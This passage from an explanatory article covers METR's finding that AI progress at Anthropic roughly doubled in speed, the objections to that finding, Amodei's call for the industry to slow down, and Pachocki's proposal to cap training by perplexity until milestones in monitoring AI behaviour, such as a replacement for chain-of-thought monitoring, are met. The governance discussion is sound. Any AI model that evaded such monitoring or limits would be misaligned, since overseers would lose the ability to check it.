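The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimated from the benchmark scores that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR found that computing power had not grown faster overall, but this does not fully answer Ord's objection, because a company can use steadily growing computing power for a few very large runs.

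Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, replied that the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic had let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. METR tried different statistical methods and left out various models and benchmarks, and nearly all the results stayed close to 2.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares the company's models with those of other companies instead of with its own earlier ones. Anthropic might have been catching up, or its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to undermine it, but found it convincing.

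The acceleration may also have begun before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A better training method can speed up progress without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. But METR's baseline covers much of the period when reasoning models spread, so the doubling METR found came on top of at least part of that improvement.

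Another difficulty is that the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Anthropic's models may have improved less at messier work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. They may also have improved more than the benchmarks suggest. METR noted that mathematics scores had not risen much faster, even as AI helped solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported later in November that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure in public models.

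METR's report does not settle whether the acceleration will be self-reinforcing. If each doubling of speed halved the time to the next, two years of progress at the old pace would take 12 months, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Even infinitely many such steps would take no more than two years in total, and one of those years has already passed. This is roughly why Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

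The conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption that the intervals keep halving, a problem that critics also found in AI 2027's timelines model. A feedback loop sustains itself only if better AI speeds up research by more than discoveries getting harder slows it down. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a model of whether the feedback could be that strong. One year at double speed shows that AI can raise the pace of research, but a year is too short to tell whether the pace will keep rising.

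### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Given METR's findings, the call seems well founded but also awkward, because Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had been speeding up. In June, Anthropic had said it would slow down or pause only if its closest competitors verifiably did the same.

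Verification requires a measure that competitors can check, and METR's estimate is a poor candidate. Producing it took 11 weeks of privileged access, and most of the evidence is secret. It also compares a company with its own past, so a company that had always been fast would appear not to be accelerating.

### Pachocki's proposal for limits based on perplexity

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models past a limit until they met an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitoring models' chains of thought.

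A language model predicts text by giving each possible next token a probability. To find its log-perplexity, testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average the results and reverse the sign. A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

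The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores OpenAI published for its models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on internal OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki wrote that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

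The proposal defines a stage by progress in training. The limit would apply whether a company planned to sell the model, use it only for research or never use it, and regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, perhaps faster than monitoring and safety can improve, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

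Perplexity can still measure improvement long after models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks, because they can keep getting better at predicting text. Sam Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

Mint's *Explained* sets out several weaknesses that Pachocki listed himself. Developers train and test their models on different data, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI might not be equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on, and someone they all trusted to keep it secret. Perplexity also does not correspond directly to any dangerous ability, so a government could not tell from a score alone whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

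Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a limit that was slightly too loose could allow much more capability.

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could stop just short of the limit and keep improving the model with reinforcement learning. Pachocki's limits would also include other measurements, which would have to cover this kind of training.

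Pachocki also did not name a first limit, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which adds that rival companies would need some way to trust one another's scores, probably through outside audits. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 suggests where OpenAI might want to stop, but no other developer is known to have agreed to the plan.
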